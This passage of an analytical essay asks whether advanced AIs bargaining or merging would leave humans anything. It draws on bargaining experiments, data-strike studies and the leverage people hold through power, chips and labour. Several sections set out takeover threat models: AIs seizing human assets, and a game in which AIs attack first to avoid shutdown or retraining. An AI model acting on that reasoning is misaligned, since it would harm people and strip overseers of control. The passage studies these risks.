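In the later rounds, averaged in the first row, the dummy got about a twelfth of the total and the proposer kept nearly 60%. Proposers gave less to the dummy when the responder couldn't see the dummy's share, and less to the responder when the responder couldn't see their own share. Güth and van Damme concluded that proposers had no real interest in fairness, and that it influenced them only as a social norm that others could monitor.

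Responders did little to protect the dummy, the third party with no say. They rejected 39 of 540 proposals, 23 of them when they could see only the dummy's share. But they rejected high shares for the dummy as well as low ones, apparently because they treated the dummy's share as a clue to their own. Experienced responders never rejected a proposal purely for the dummy's sake.

Refusing would have been a poor way to help the inactive player, since it left that player with nothing too. *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Riedl and Výrašteková, 2002) describes two later experiments in which the inactive player instead received a consolation prize after a refusal. Responders still did not care how large the prize was. The paper also describes an experiment in which proposers could exclude one of two responders from the bargaining. They did so when it seemed profitable,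 and the remaining responder did not punish them for it.

Riedl and Výrašteková report that the 1998 version of Güth and van Damme's study has the same main result, that neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care about the dummy. Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, adds that players mostly agreed on an equal three-way split in the early rounds. The dummy lost out later, as proposers learned to use the advantage of making the only offer. AIs that understood their bargaining position from the start would probably act more like the experienced players.

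Riedl and Výrašteková's own experiment suggests that people are not always so indifferent. A proposer divided 3,000 points with two responders, and either responder could reduce the proposer's payoff to zero by refusing. About half of the responders considered only their own share. Of the rest, some refused proposals that gave the other responder too little, and others refused proposals that gave the other responder too much. Concern about a third party can therefore be hostile, although the third party here was not powerless, because it had a veto.

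### Two negotiators and an outsider

An ultimatum gives the proposer an advantage that AIs negotiating a merger might not have over each other. Schwaninger (2019), in *I Share, if You Share*, studied a more equal negotiation with 144 students in Vienna. In each session, 16 students negotiated in pairs and eight were outsiders. Each pair had two minutes to divide 72 points among themselves and one outsider. The negotiators could make as many offers as they liked but could not send messages. If they failed to agree, all three people got nothing. Each session had 20 rounds, and in the last 15 each negotiator met every other negotiator in the session once.

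The outsider got 15.8% of the points on average, or about 11 of the 72. An equal share would have been 24. But shares varied widely. In the last 15 rounds, about 35% of outsiders got nothing, about 24% got exactly a third, and another 10% got a sixth.

The negotiators almost always contributed equally to the outsider's share. Of the 703 deals they reached in those rounds, 456 gave the outsider something, and in 94.1% of these the negotiators kept equal amounts for themselves. None of the 720 opening offers required the proposer to contribute more than the partner to the outsider's share. In 890 of the 2,288 counteroffers that followed, the negotiators suggested giving the outsider more, but they offered to contribute more of it themselves in only 31.

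Schwaninger explains this with a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people compare their own payoff with each other person's. With three people, the utility of each is:

own points − (α/2) × (total points by which others are ahead) − (β/2) × (total points by which others are behind)

The number α measures how much someone dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. The model assumes that β is less than 1 and no greater than α.

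Suppose that two negotiators are about to take 36 points each and leave the outsider with nothing. If one of them gives up a point alone, the split becomes 35, 36 and 1. The giver loses a point and falls one point behind the partner, but is now only 34 points ahead of the outsider instead of 36. The change in the giver's utility is:

−1 + β − α/2

This is always negative, because β is less than 1. If both give up a point, the split is 35, 35 and 2. Each is now 33 points ahead of the outsider and level with the partner, so the change in utility for each is:

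−1 + 1.5β

This is positive if β is greater than 2/3. A joint gift is more attractive because the partner matches each point a negotiator gives, and neither falls behind the other.

When one negotiator wants to share and the other does not, the result depends on who feels more strongly, which Schwaninger models with the Nash bargaining solution. If the first negotiator has a β of 0.45, the outsider gets nothing when the second negotiator's β is 0.7 and a full third when it is 0.9. With the first β still at 0.45, the formula gives a compromise only if the second negotiator's β is between about 0.83 and 0.88, which helps explain why so many deals were all or nothing.

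Fehr and Schmidt's model fitted these deals better than the alternatives Schwaninger tried, with an average error of about 2.3 points. It did much worse in Riedl and Výrašteková's experiment, where only one responder behaved entirely as a model of this kind predicts. The model may therefore describe this kind of negotiation well, but not how people treat outsiders in general.

### Does having to agree make people less generous?

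Schwaninger's participants also played a dictator game in which each divided 72 points among three people, including themselves, without consulting anyone. They gave each recipient 23.8% on average, while the outsider in the negotiations got 15.8%. The comparison is not exact, because a dictator has two passive people to give to instead of one. Still, those who gave more when they decided alone also tended to give more when they negotiated, so bargaining reduced their generosity but did not eliminate it.

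Schwaninger's later paper reviews other experiments with several dictators. In one, each dictator decided independently but could respond to what another dictator gave. Only 13% of participants matched the other's gift, about half ignored it, and 36% gave more to make up for the other's selfishness. When dictators in the same study could communicate and had to keep their promises, they kept equal amounts in 75% of their agreements. People seem to insist on equal sacrifice mainly when they have to decide together.

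In another experiment, recipients got more on average when the researchers implemented the mean of the dictators' proposals than when the dictators had to reach a consensus. Averaging gives a generous dictator some influence whatever the others want, but when consensus is required, the least generous can refuse to agree to a larger gift. AIs negotiating a merger would be closer to the consensus case, even though the merged utility function adds up their goals, because each could refuse to merge until the others accepted its terms.

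However, sharing required a large sacrifice in all these games. In Schwaninger's negotiations, every point the outsider received was one a negotiator gave up. Sparing humanity might take so few resources that the indirect weight from one AI's slight concern would be enough, whether or not the other AIs shared that concern. These experiments are therefore better evidence about whether AIs would give people a large share than about whether AIs would let people survive.

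### When the outsider can speak

The outsiders in these negotiations were silent. In Lu and Stancsics's experiment, three players had five minutes to bargain by online chat and could write anything they liked. In one version, one player was a null player, who would get nothing under the Shapley value or in the core. This player got about a fifth of the total on average.

| Experiment | Who decides | Could the powerless player speak? | The powerless player's average share |
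|---|---|---|---|
| Güth and van Damme, whole proposal visible, later rounds | A proposer, subject to one responder's refusal | No | About 8% |
| Schwaninger | Two negotiators who must agree | No | 15.8% |
| Lu and Stancsics | Three players in a chat | Yes | About 20% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the higher share to the chat. Lu and Stancsics found that players often argued about fairness, and a player who is present can make such an argument. The researchers also reassigned roles every round, so a player who was useful in one round might be less useful in the next. That gives people a selfish reason to be kind to the weak, much like AIs that insure each other against becoming useless. Advanced AIs would not expect to swap roles with humans. Humans might still be able to plead their case to the AIs, but animals and people not yet born could not.

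### Can a weak threat be worse than no threat?

In a modified ultimatum game, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008, *Less power or powerless?*) found that offers to the recipient fell as the balance of power shifted towards the person dividing the money, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all. Bargaining theory instead predicts that a party's share shrinks steadily as its consent loses value.

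The psychologists attribute the rise to a change in how the person dividing the money saw the situation. In their account, that person naturally asks how little a recipient with some power will accept, but stops asking this when the recipient has none and instead feels responsible for someone who depends on them. Recipients did not foresee this. They preferred more power to less and expected to do especially badly with none.

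A weak threat could then be worse than none, because it keeps the other side thinking strategically without being strong enough to win much. *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining* (2011) suggests another disadvantage. Recipients in the study were more likely to deceive when they were in a weak position, because they feared a low offer. If the stronger side discovered the deception, it would have less reason to feel responsible for them.

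The rise in offers to the powerless may not be general. In *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With* (2025), responders could reject a proposer's division only through collective action, which the researchers made easy, medium, hard or impossible. Proposers divided resources more equally in the easy and medium conditions than in the hard and impossible ones. This comparison groups the last two conditions together, so it could hide a small rise between hard and impossible. But when responders were powerless, proposers did not return to the more equal divisions they made when rejection was easy.

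Güth and van Damme's dummy was powerless too and got very little. One possible reason is that the proposers still had to satisfy a responder, so they were thinking about strategy and may have felt little responsibility for the dummy. AIs bargaining with each other over a merger would be in a similar position. Van Damme writes in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014) that the three-person game convinced him of how much behaviour depends on context.

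Giving up weak leverage over AIs in the hope of kinder treatment would be a mistake. Handgraaf and colleagues' explanation requires a decision-maker who feels responsible for the helpless. An AI without that feeling would offer people less as their leverage declined, and nothing once they had none.

### Language models in the same games

The experiments with people show that a powerless party's share depends on what the deciders care about and how they have to reach agreement. AIs with similar preferences might also leave outsiders something, but the experiments give no reason to expect AIs to have those preferences.

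Researchers have begun to give the same games to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) prompts several models with task descriptions from dictator experiments on people, and notes that slight changes in a prompt can significantly change a model's decisions. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model $100 to divide and compares two sets of instructions that differ only in whether they call the model "generous" or "selfish".

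*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests how induced emotions affect the way models divide sums of $5 to $15. Models that reason before answering gave more under induced sadness than under an induced neutral state, as people do. Models that answer directly were less consistent.

These results are weak evidence about what an advanced AI would do with real resources. A model that "keeps" $80 in a dictator game does not receive any money, so it gives up nothing by sharing. Its training data probably also includes descriptions of the game, so it may be reproducing how people play. If its choices change with its instructions or an induced mood, a powerless party could not rely on them. An AI that negotiated a merger would presumably act on more stable goals, which the game may not reveal.

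Developers may also have commercial reasons to make AI negotiators less generous than people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between buyers and suppliers, argues that the central question is whether such agents advance the economic interests of the firms they represent, not whether they bargain like humans. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) takes a similar view, giving the example of a person who lets an agent access their bank account but would not want it to donate indiscriminately to charity. On this view, agents should cooperate only when both sides benefit. An agent that gave part of the proceeds to an outsider would therefore be making a mistake, unless the person or firm it represented wanted this.

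People may still want their agents to be fair. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people to rate how appropriate different choices were in games that included language models acting on someone's behalf. In the dictator game, the estimated rating was −0.75 for giving nothing, rose to 0.78 for giving 5 units, and was lower for giving 6 or 7. If users demanded that their agents follow this norm, developers would have a reason to train them to share. But the norm concerns the other player in a two-person game. It may not extend to a third party with no say, since Güth and van Damme's proposers gave their responder about four times as much as the dummy.

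## What do people control that advanced AIs would need?

An AI with no wish to be generous might still trade for something it needed. People own or operate almost everything that today's AI systems depend on, including power stations, chip factories and much of the data that models learn from. How much bargaining power this could give people in a merger depends on how easily the AIs could get the same things without their consent.

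### How much could people charge?

For any asset, the AIs would pay no more than the smallest of three amounts:

- what the asset is worth to them;
- what it would cost them to replace it;
- what it would cost them to seize it.

This ceiling is the e of the earlier bargaining example, the amount that human consent is worth to the AIs.

Suppose people run the power stations and data centres that a group of AIs depends on, and their work is worth 40 units a year to the AIs. Forcing people to do it would take 30 units a year, because the AIs would need guards and would get careless work. Using robots would take 60. The most the AIs would give people for the work is therefore 30. Once robots can do it for less than 30, the limit is the amount the robots need, and it falls as they need less.

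| Cost of using robots | The most people could charge | What people get if the AIs can use their alternative during a deadlock | What people get if the AIs must leave the talks for good to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last two columns assume equal bargaining skill. The AIs' alternative is treated as a disagreement payoff in the first of these columns and as an outside option in the second. The work is worth 40 to the AIs in every row, so a job can remain essential while the people who do it lose nearly all their leverage.

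Replacing people also takes time. If the robots would not be ready for two years, the AIs would lose 80 units while they waited, which adds to the cost of replacing people. But the delay helps people only if a strike catches the AIs unprepared. AIs that expected a strike could keep paying people until the robots were ready and then stop.

The ceilings for different assets can't be added together. If the AIs need both chips and electricity to produce 100 units, the chip makers and the power companies could each stop all production, but together they can't get more than 100 units. The test also covers only withholding. People who destroyed an asset could make the AIs lose more than the ceiling. A legal title makes an asset harder to seize only if somebody enforces it.

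### Power stations, chip factories and the people who run them

Losing some of these assets would affect an AI sooner than losing others. An AI stops running when it loses power. If the chip factories closed, it could keep running on the chips it had, but it could not expand, and after some years it could not replace the ones that failed. If people refused to do maintenance, cooling systems and power lines would gradually break down.

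Buildings and machines are easier to seize than the work of people who know how to run them. An AI might seize a power station through its software, but somebody would still have to repair the turbines. That protects the engineers only while the AI needs their knowledge. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks how many people a population of AIs would need, and whether those people would need expertise or the AI could "just direct them around". If it could, anyone able to hold a tool and follow instructions could replace an engineer, and the most an engineer could demand would fall to an ordinary wage even before robots arrived.

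For now, people can still restrict how AIs are trained, distributed and powered. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, within days of its release. A developer that halts a training run, or a grid operator that refuses to connect a new data centre, uses the same kind of control. These controls work because companies obey the law and their own managers, and because the models cannot yet keep themselves running. A successful pause is good evidence about who is in control today, but it does not test whether people could refuse an AI that was able to resist.

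People have also begun to give up some of this control. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The AIs could now write most of it without them, so threatening to refuse would give the researchers much less bargaining power than it would have a few years ago.

### How long would AIs need human workers?

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. The AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace all the equipment they run on, which is far beyond today's systems. In the abstract of *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) writes that AIs could plausibly reach this milestone within five to ten years. In the Asterisk conversation, she says they are more likely than not to reach it within ten.

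Human labour might become more valuable to the AIs before it becomes useless. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AIs direct human workers, and argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In a later stage, robots replace the workers. People could therefore have more valuable labour to withhold shortly before robots replace them than they have today. But each worker would be easier to replace with another, so workers would have to strike together to benefit.

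The ceiling would stay above zero for a while after AIs became self-sufficient, because AIs that could only just survive alone would still pay people to help them grow faster. How quickly that demand faded would depend on how fast robots could build more robots. Binder estimates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Suppose that human workers contribute 100 units a year and robots start at 1. At Binder's rate, the robots would overtake the humans in the seventh year, and after 14 years humans would contribute less than 1% of the total.

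80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* considers a faster possibility, in which the machine economy copies all its components every few months and the number of humans no longer affects growth. If that economy doubled every three months, the same 14 doublings would take three and a half years.

These estimates describe how fast robots could multiply once AI can do all the thinking and machines can do the physical work. They are weaker evidence about when robots will be able to maintain a power grid or a chip factory, because that depends on skills that industrial growth figures do not measure. If robots took a long time to learn those skills, people would keep their leverage for longer, even if AIs were already much better than people at research and planning.

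Ajeya Cotra also describes a later stage, well after AIs become self-sufficient, when humans would be "worse than useless" for achieving anything in the physical world. The AIs would then do better without human help even if it were free, so the value of that help would be zero, and so would the ceiling.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Economists have a standard argument that people could go on trading with AIs that outperformed them at everything. It goes back to David Ricardo, who used it to explain trade between countries. Suppose that a robot can make 100 parts or do 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can make 1 part or do 1 repair. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 parts for each repair it does, while the person gives up only 1. If the robot's owner gives the person 4 parts for a repair, the owner gains 6 parts and the person gains 3. Economists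 say that the person has a comparative advantage in repairs.

However, a gain from trade may be too small to live on. Suppose the land, energy and materials that support a person for each hour of work could instead yield 6 parts. The person can live on this trade as long as a repair sells for at least 6 parts, and the owner will give up to 10.

Now suppose the AIs can build as many robots as they like, at a full cost of 20 parts per hour of robot work. Each extra robot does 10 repairs an hour, so a repair costs 2 parts, and the AIs will not pay a person more than that. The person still gains by trading, because 2 parts is more than the 1 they could make alone. But wages no longer cover upkeep, so a person would need their own land to survive, and could then trade a little on the side.

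| | The most the AIs would pay for a repair | A person's upkeep | Can the person live on the wage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of robots | 10 parts | 6 parts | Yes, if they bargain for 6 or more |
| The AIs can build more robots | 2 parts | 6 parts | No |

The AIs would then do better to use the person's land themselves. In this example, the land that supports one hour of human work would yield 6 parts if the AIs used it, while the hour of work is worth only 2. Comparative advantage explains why two parties gain from trade when each keeps what it owns, but it doesn't give the stronger party a reason to leave the weaker one its property.

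It is hard to say when machines would reach this point, because people are efficient in some ways. A human body uses only about 100 watts, but people also need farmland, housing and a breathable atmosphere, and they spend most of their lives not working. A machine could use more energy per hour than a person and still need fewer resources overall.

### Why don't people trade with ants?

People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of work people would pay for. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry glue to a crack in a wall. She calculates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3. The ants might keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for perhaps $5 a day.

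People couldn't get this work by force either, because killing ants and taking their soil doesn't get floors cleaned. Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts and memory to keep a bargain. AIs would not have this communication problem with people, because they can talk to each other.

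The simplest service ants could offer is to leave. A commenter on the post imagines ants telling a homeowner that poisoning them would cost $20, but that they would move out for $1. The ceiling on what their departure is worth is the $20 it would cost to remove them. But the ants might not get even $1. If the homeowner would certainly poison them otherwise, they have far more than $20 to lose, so under the Nash solution they would have to pay the homeowner, like the victim in the earlier attack example, if they had anything to pay with. People asked to make way for AIs could be in the same position, and would then get much less than the ceiling.

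Another commenter lists four conditions for trade with ant colonies:

1. People could communicate with them cheaply.
2. The colonies would keep their bargains.
3. There would be some useful work that they did reliably.
4. No other technology could do the work with fewer resources, including ants engineered to eat less and accept worse terms.

This commenter expects the last condition to fail for humans and AIs. AIs that wanted electricity would not pay people to pedal generators, even if people were willing, because there are better ways to generate it. Grace accepts much of this. She notes that ants can do many things people can't, and that people may eventually have no such advantage over AIs. She is less sure this would happen by the time AIs became very powerful.

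People's treatment of other animals suggests that being able to communicate may not lead to trade. Dogs understand some instructions and rewards, but people mostly relied on breeding wolves into animals that wanted to obey. Beekeepers breed their bees, move the hives where they like, and replace the honey they take with syrup. People have a reason to keep bees alive because bees are useful, hard to replace and numerous, but the bees have not negotiated how they are treated. An AI that could alter human bodies or minds might likewise find doing so cheaper than paying wages.

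Grace is right that the ant comparison leaves out an important human ability, which is talking. Being able to talk makes a deal with humans easy to arrange and could let people collect payment for work that AIs needed, but it doesn't make AIs need the work.

### What happens when people withhold their data?

AI companies also depend on people for data, and researchers have tried to measure how much leverage this gives people. In a data strike, people delete their data or stop supplying it until a company meets their demands. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated such strikes against a system that recommends films. The main dataset contained a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. The researchers removed the ratings of randomly chosen users, retrained the system, and counted how many of the films each person had liked appeared near the top of that person's recommendations.

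With all the data, the system found 77.4% of these films. That fell to 76.7% when 30% of users went on strike but kept using the service. It fell to 53.9% when the same share left altogether, because the system could no longer serve the users who had left.

The 0.7-point fall means the strike removed about half of the benefit of personal recommendations, because a system that used only each film's average rating did just 1.4 points worse than the full system. The researchers note that this small margin can be worth a lot of money, citing an estimate of $1 billion for Netflix.

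The strike did less damage in a dataset with 20 times as many ratings. There, a strike by 30% of users destroyed 37.0% of the benefit, and the damage to everyone else was much smaller.

| 30% of users strike | One million ratings | Twenty million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the benefit from personal recommendations, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| The same loss for users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

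Most of the loss in the larger dataset came from the strikers' own recommendations, which got worse because the system had no data on them. A company that wants to sell them films cares about this loss, but AIs that wanted people's data and had no interest in them as customers would care only about the second row. In that row the larger system lost almost nothing, because other people's ratings contained much the same information.

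Small groups can do better if their data is unusual. When half of the horror fans in the simulation went on strike, the remaining horror fans suffered about seven times the percentage loss of other users who did not strike. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes*, a 2026 post on Vincent's website, argues that harming the general abilities of today's general-purpose models through collective action is harder than ever, because so many people contributed to the training data. But it adds that a narrow field may have only ten real experts, and a company may need them both to supply data and to judge a model's answers.

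Users can also give their data to a competitor. *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) simulated this for four tasks, including recommending films and classifying images. When 20% of users gave their data to a small rival, its performance was at least 80% of the way from the worst in the study to that of a company with all the data. If 30% of users also deleted their data from the larger company, the gap closed by at most five more percentage points.

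This kind of leverage depends on having a rival to support. While several AIs were competing, people could offer their data to whichever promised the best terms. After a merger, those AIs would no longer compete with each other, so people could only withhold their data.

A data strike may also come too late for data that a company already has. *Data Leverage* (2020) points out that a strike's effect depends on how well regulations can force companies to retrain or delete models that learned from the withdrawn data. Without such rules, people can withhold only data they haven't yet supplied.

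### Synthetic data and learning by trial and error

Since those simulations, developers have found ways to train models with less new human data, such as using synthetic data generated by existing models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that when developers first trained models on human preferences, only people could write good enough answers and give reliable feedback on them. That quickly stopped being true as models improved, and synthetic data is now far cheaper than human data.

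Models can also learn through reinforcement learning, in which they try many solutions and learn from the ones that succeed. In mathematics and programming, a computer program can often check the result, so nobody has to grade it. *Absolute Zero* (2025) also removes the need for problems and answers written by people, by training the model through self-play. It reports better combined results in mathematics and coding than earlier models that used tens of thousands of expert-labelled examples. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks, including ones that involve several applications, without human-written tasks, demonstrations or reward labels.

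Under the ceiling test, these methods make new human data easier to replace, but they do not show that a model could have done without human data from the start. *Absolute Zero* began with models that had already learned from a large body of human text. However, people have already handed over that text and can no longer withhold it.

The methods also work less well where success is hard to check. *CPMobius* (2026) argues that reliable checks become more expensive as models overtake human experts in specialised fields. It adds that models trained without human data can learn from misleading rewards, repeat themselves or collapse. A program can test whether code runs, but it can't easily test whether a treatment plan suits a patient or a contract protects a client.

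This helps explain why companies still spend heavily on human experts. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, originally a job site for college graduates, now brings in nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million. The industry hires lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers.

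The spending shows that expert judgement is valuable, but not that the experts have lasting leverage. A doctor who grades a thousand answers may help a model learn to grade the next thousand, which would make doctors' judgement easier to replace. Doctors might get better terms by refusing to grade until they had a permanent share of the proceeds, but any doctor who accepted an ordinary fee would weaken the others' position.

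### Are living humans worth keeping for what AIs could learn from them?

Data about people might stay valuable to AIs even if data produced by people did not. Humans are the only civilisation known to have built AIs, so AIs that expected to meet aliens might want to study humans for clues about how such civilisations behave. They might also keep people around in case people later proved useful in some unforeseeable way.

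Both arguments give AIs a reason to keep some people, but the ceiling depends on how many they would keep and in what form. Statistically, the number could be small. A random sample of 1,000 people usually gives the proportion who hold some opinion to within about three percentage points, and a sample of a million to within about a tenth of a point. The size of the whole population makes almost no difference to this accuracy. If AIs valued people only as a source of this kind of information, most of the world's eight billion people would add very little.

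Keeping records might take even fewer resources. AIs would have humanity's books, videos and medical files, and perhaps scans of human brains, which Soares thinks an AI might store to sell to aliens later. If AIs thought they might want to use humans in future, they could keep genetic material instead of a living population.

A sample of a thousand people cannot show how a world of eight billion would trade, go to war or invent things, and old records cannot show what people would have done next. An AI that wanted to watch history continue would have to keep a large society running, or simulate one in enough detail to serve the same purpose. Even then, it would want people to behave naturally, not necessarily to live well. It could have a reason not to help them, just as biologists who study a disease in wild animals have a reason not to cure it.

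People would also find it difficult to withhold this kind of information. They might refuse to take part in experiments or to answer questions truthfully, but an AI can learn from watching them whether or not they agree to it. To prevent that, they would have to stop living as they normally do.

### Could the holders act together?

Different people hold these assets, although the examples so far have treated them as one party. If ten companies can each supply the electricity that an AI needs, the AI can replace any one of them. The most each company can charge is then close to what its competitors charge, even if the AI could not survive a refusal by all ten. The same thing happened in the earlier example of the core, where two countries competed to help a single AI.

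| Asset | Who holds it | What AIs could do if one holder refused |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Utilities and the governments that regulate them | Buy it elsewhere |
| New chips | A small number of manufacturers | Use older chips for longer, or pay another manufacturer |
| Physical labour | Most adults | Hire someone else |
| Ordinary text and usage data | Nearly everyone, and anyone with a copy | Use a copy, similar data or synthetic data |
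| Expert judgement in a narrow field | Perhaps a few dozen people | Offer the others more |

Data holders face a particular difficulty because data is so easy to copy. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that competition pushes the price of information towards the cost of copying it, which is almost nothing. They propose that journalists, researchers and ordinary users form coalitions to negotiate with AI companies over payment and data use. They also want governments to clarify that such coalitions do not break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

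Some workers have already bargained over AI in this way. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how the Writers Guild of America won an agreement in 2023 that barred employers from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. These unions bargained with human employers who needed their members and whom a court could hold to the contract. Their success is encouraging for bargaining with AI companies, but AIs that could replace the members and ignore the courts would have no similar reason to agree.

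*Sync or Sink* (2025) studies groups that try to influence a model by altering their data in an agreed way, for example by inserting a hidden mark. It finds that poor coordination weakens the effect, and that in some cases a smaller, better-coordinated group does better than a larger one. Boycotts are easier to join. QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI, claimed 1.5 million participants in early 2026, according to the guide to data strikes. But a boycott works by taking away customers, so it would not hurt an AI that no longer needed human ones.

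The holders also have a reason to give up their leverage. Suppose 100 firms each employ people whose work AIs depend on. A firm that replaces its workers with robots earns 1 extra unit but lowers the total that the firms could charge the AIs by 5 units. This loss is split equally among the 100 firms, so the firm that automates loses only 0.05 units and does better to automate whatever the others do. If all of them automate, each gains at most 1 unit and loses 5. The 80,000 Hours page describes this kind of competition, in which companies run entirely by AIs drive those that rely on human decisions out of business.

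Governments could prevent people from losing their leverage over advanced AIs by limiting how fast firms automate, but governments compete with each other, as firms do. A country that kept people in charge of its power stations would preserve some leverage for everyone while bearing most of the expense itself.

The owners of chip factories and power grids would find it easiest to cooperate with each other, because there are relatively few of them, but they would be bargaining for themselves. If a dozen companies won a place in the merger by threatening to withhold chips, the merged utility function would give weight to what their owners wanted. Everyone else, including animals and people not yet born, would count only as far as those owners cared about them.

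## Would advanced AIs honour human property and legal rights?

The owners of chip factories and power grids can withhold them only while their property rights are honoured. A land deed or share certificate gives its holder leverage over AIs only if somebody would enforce it against them, or if the AIs would lose something else by ignoring it.

Suppose people own land that is worth 100 units to a group of AIs, and driving the owners off would cost the AIs 2. The owners could then charge at most 2 for the land. If a court could make the AIs pay 150 for taking it, the AIs would do better to buy it, and the owners could charge up to 100. But the court would have to be stronger than the AIs or backed by other AIs. Without such a court, the land is safe only if taking it would hurt the AIs about as much in some other way.

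Writers on AI have suggested three reasons why advanced AIs might honour human property and legal rights. Violating these rights could damage the law that AIs use among themselves, end profitable trade with humans, or make AIs fear for their own property.

### Hanson's shared law

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson compared living among robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who obey the law and respect property. Hanson thought that if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they used with humans, people could live comfortably on what they owned for a long time, though not at the centre of events.

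The argument depends on the same law covering humans and robots. Robots that had disputes with each other would need contracts, titles and some way to enforce them. If human titles belonged to that system, a robot could not ignore one without weakening the rules that protected its own. Humans would not have to be useful or armed to keep their property, and they could live well on a small share. If people kept 0.1% of the world's wealth while robots multiplied the total ten-thousandfold, people would own ten times the world's total wealth today. In a market that honoured every title, that wealth would also give its owners a positive weight.

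In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai quotes Hanson's argument and replies that merged AIs would not need law among themselves, so trying to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile. Once the AIs had a single goal, they would have no separate property to protect, so none of them would worry that taking human land might weaken its own property rights.

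This reply works fully only if the merger includes every AI that matters, because a merged AI would still need some kind of law or treaty with a powerful AI outside it. But Dai's point does not require a literal merger. If AIs had any easy way to settle disputes privately, they could stop using the courts that also protect humans.

Dai also concludes that if an AI lets people shut it down or change its goals, it probably could not merge with one that doesn't, because people could then interfere with the joint successor. The AIs most willing to enforce human claims might therefore be left out of the merger. Dai expects the ability to coordinate to be an important competitive advantage, so those AIs could become less competitive and less able to protect human owners.

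### Why each side would attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein look for a reason to keep the peace that would apply even to AIs that act as one. Their model has only two players, "humans" and "AIs", which they think may be realistic because copies of the first human-level AI might share its goals and coordinate. A merged AI would fit the model equally well, so Dai's reply to Hanson doesn't undermine their argument.

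The model is about AIs of moderate power, which can evade human control and do great damage but cannot win a war without risk or loss. Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the state will help if the AI resists. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, and so do humans who foresee the AI's reasoning.

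Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs, in which an attack is anything meant to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. The AIs therefore do better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

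Threatening the AIs with punishment would not change their choice, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A contract to keep the peace would not help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to hear the case, and the losing side might not survive to bring one.

Humans could try granting AIs a right not to be deleted while still making them work for human ends. In one version, this gives the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight, which would get them 1,000, and humans would rather exploit the AIs than leave them alone, which would get humans 3,000. But the arrangement is fragile. It must give the AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, and if an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough for both.

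### How trade could make peace worth more

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then design a vaccine for people in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model of a single exchange, each side starts with 1 unit of value and would have 3 after a completed trade. Without a court, a party that took what the other delivered and gave nothing in return would have 5 and leave the other with nothing, so neither side would trade. When courts compensate the victim, a party that cheats ends up with only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

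Courts can enforce these contracts because each one is small. The other two rights make the contracts worth having. Without property rights, an AI's owner could confiscate its earnings, and without the right to sue, people could get better terms by threatening to damage it.

The two sides can repeat the exchange unless one attacks, which ends trade for good. Each side gains 3 per trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from an unopposed attack. On this account, AIs would respect human property because they wanted to keep trading with its owners.

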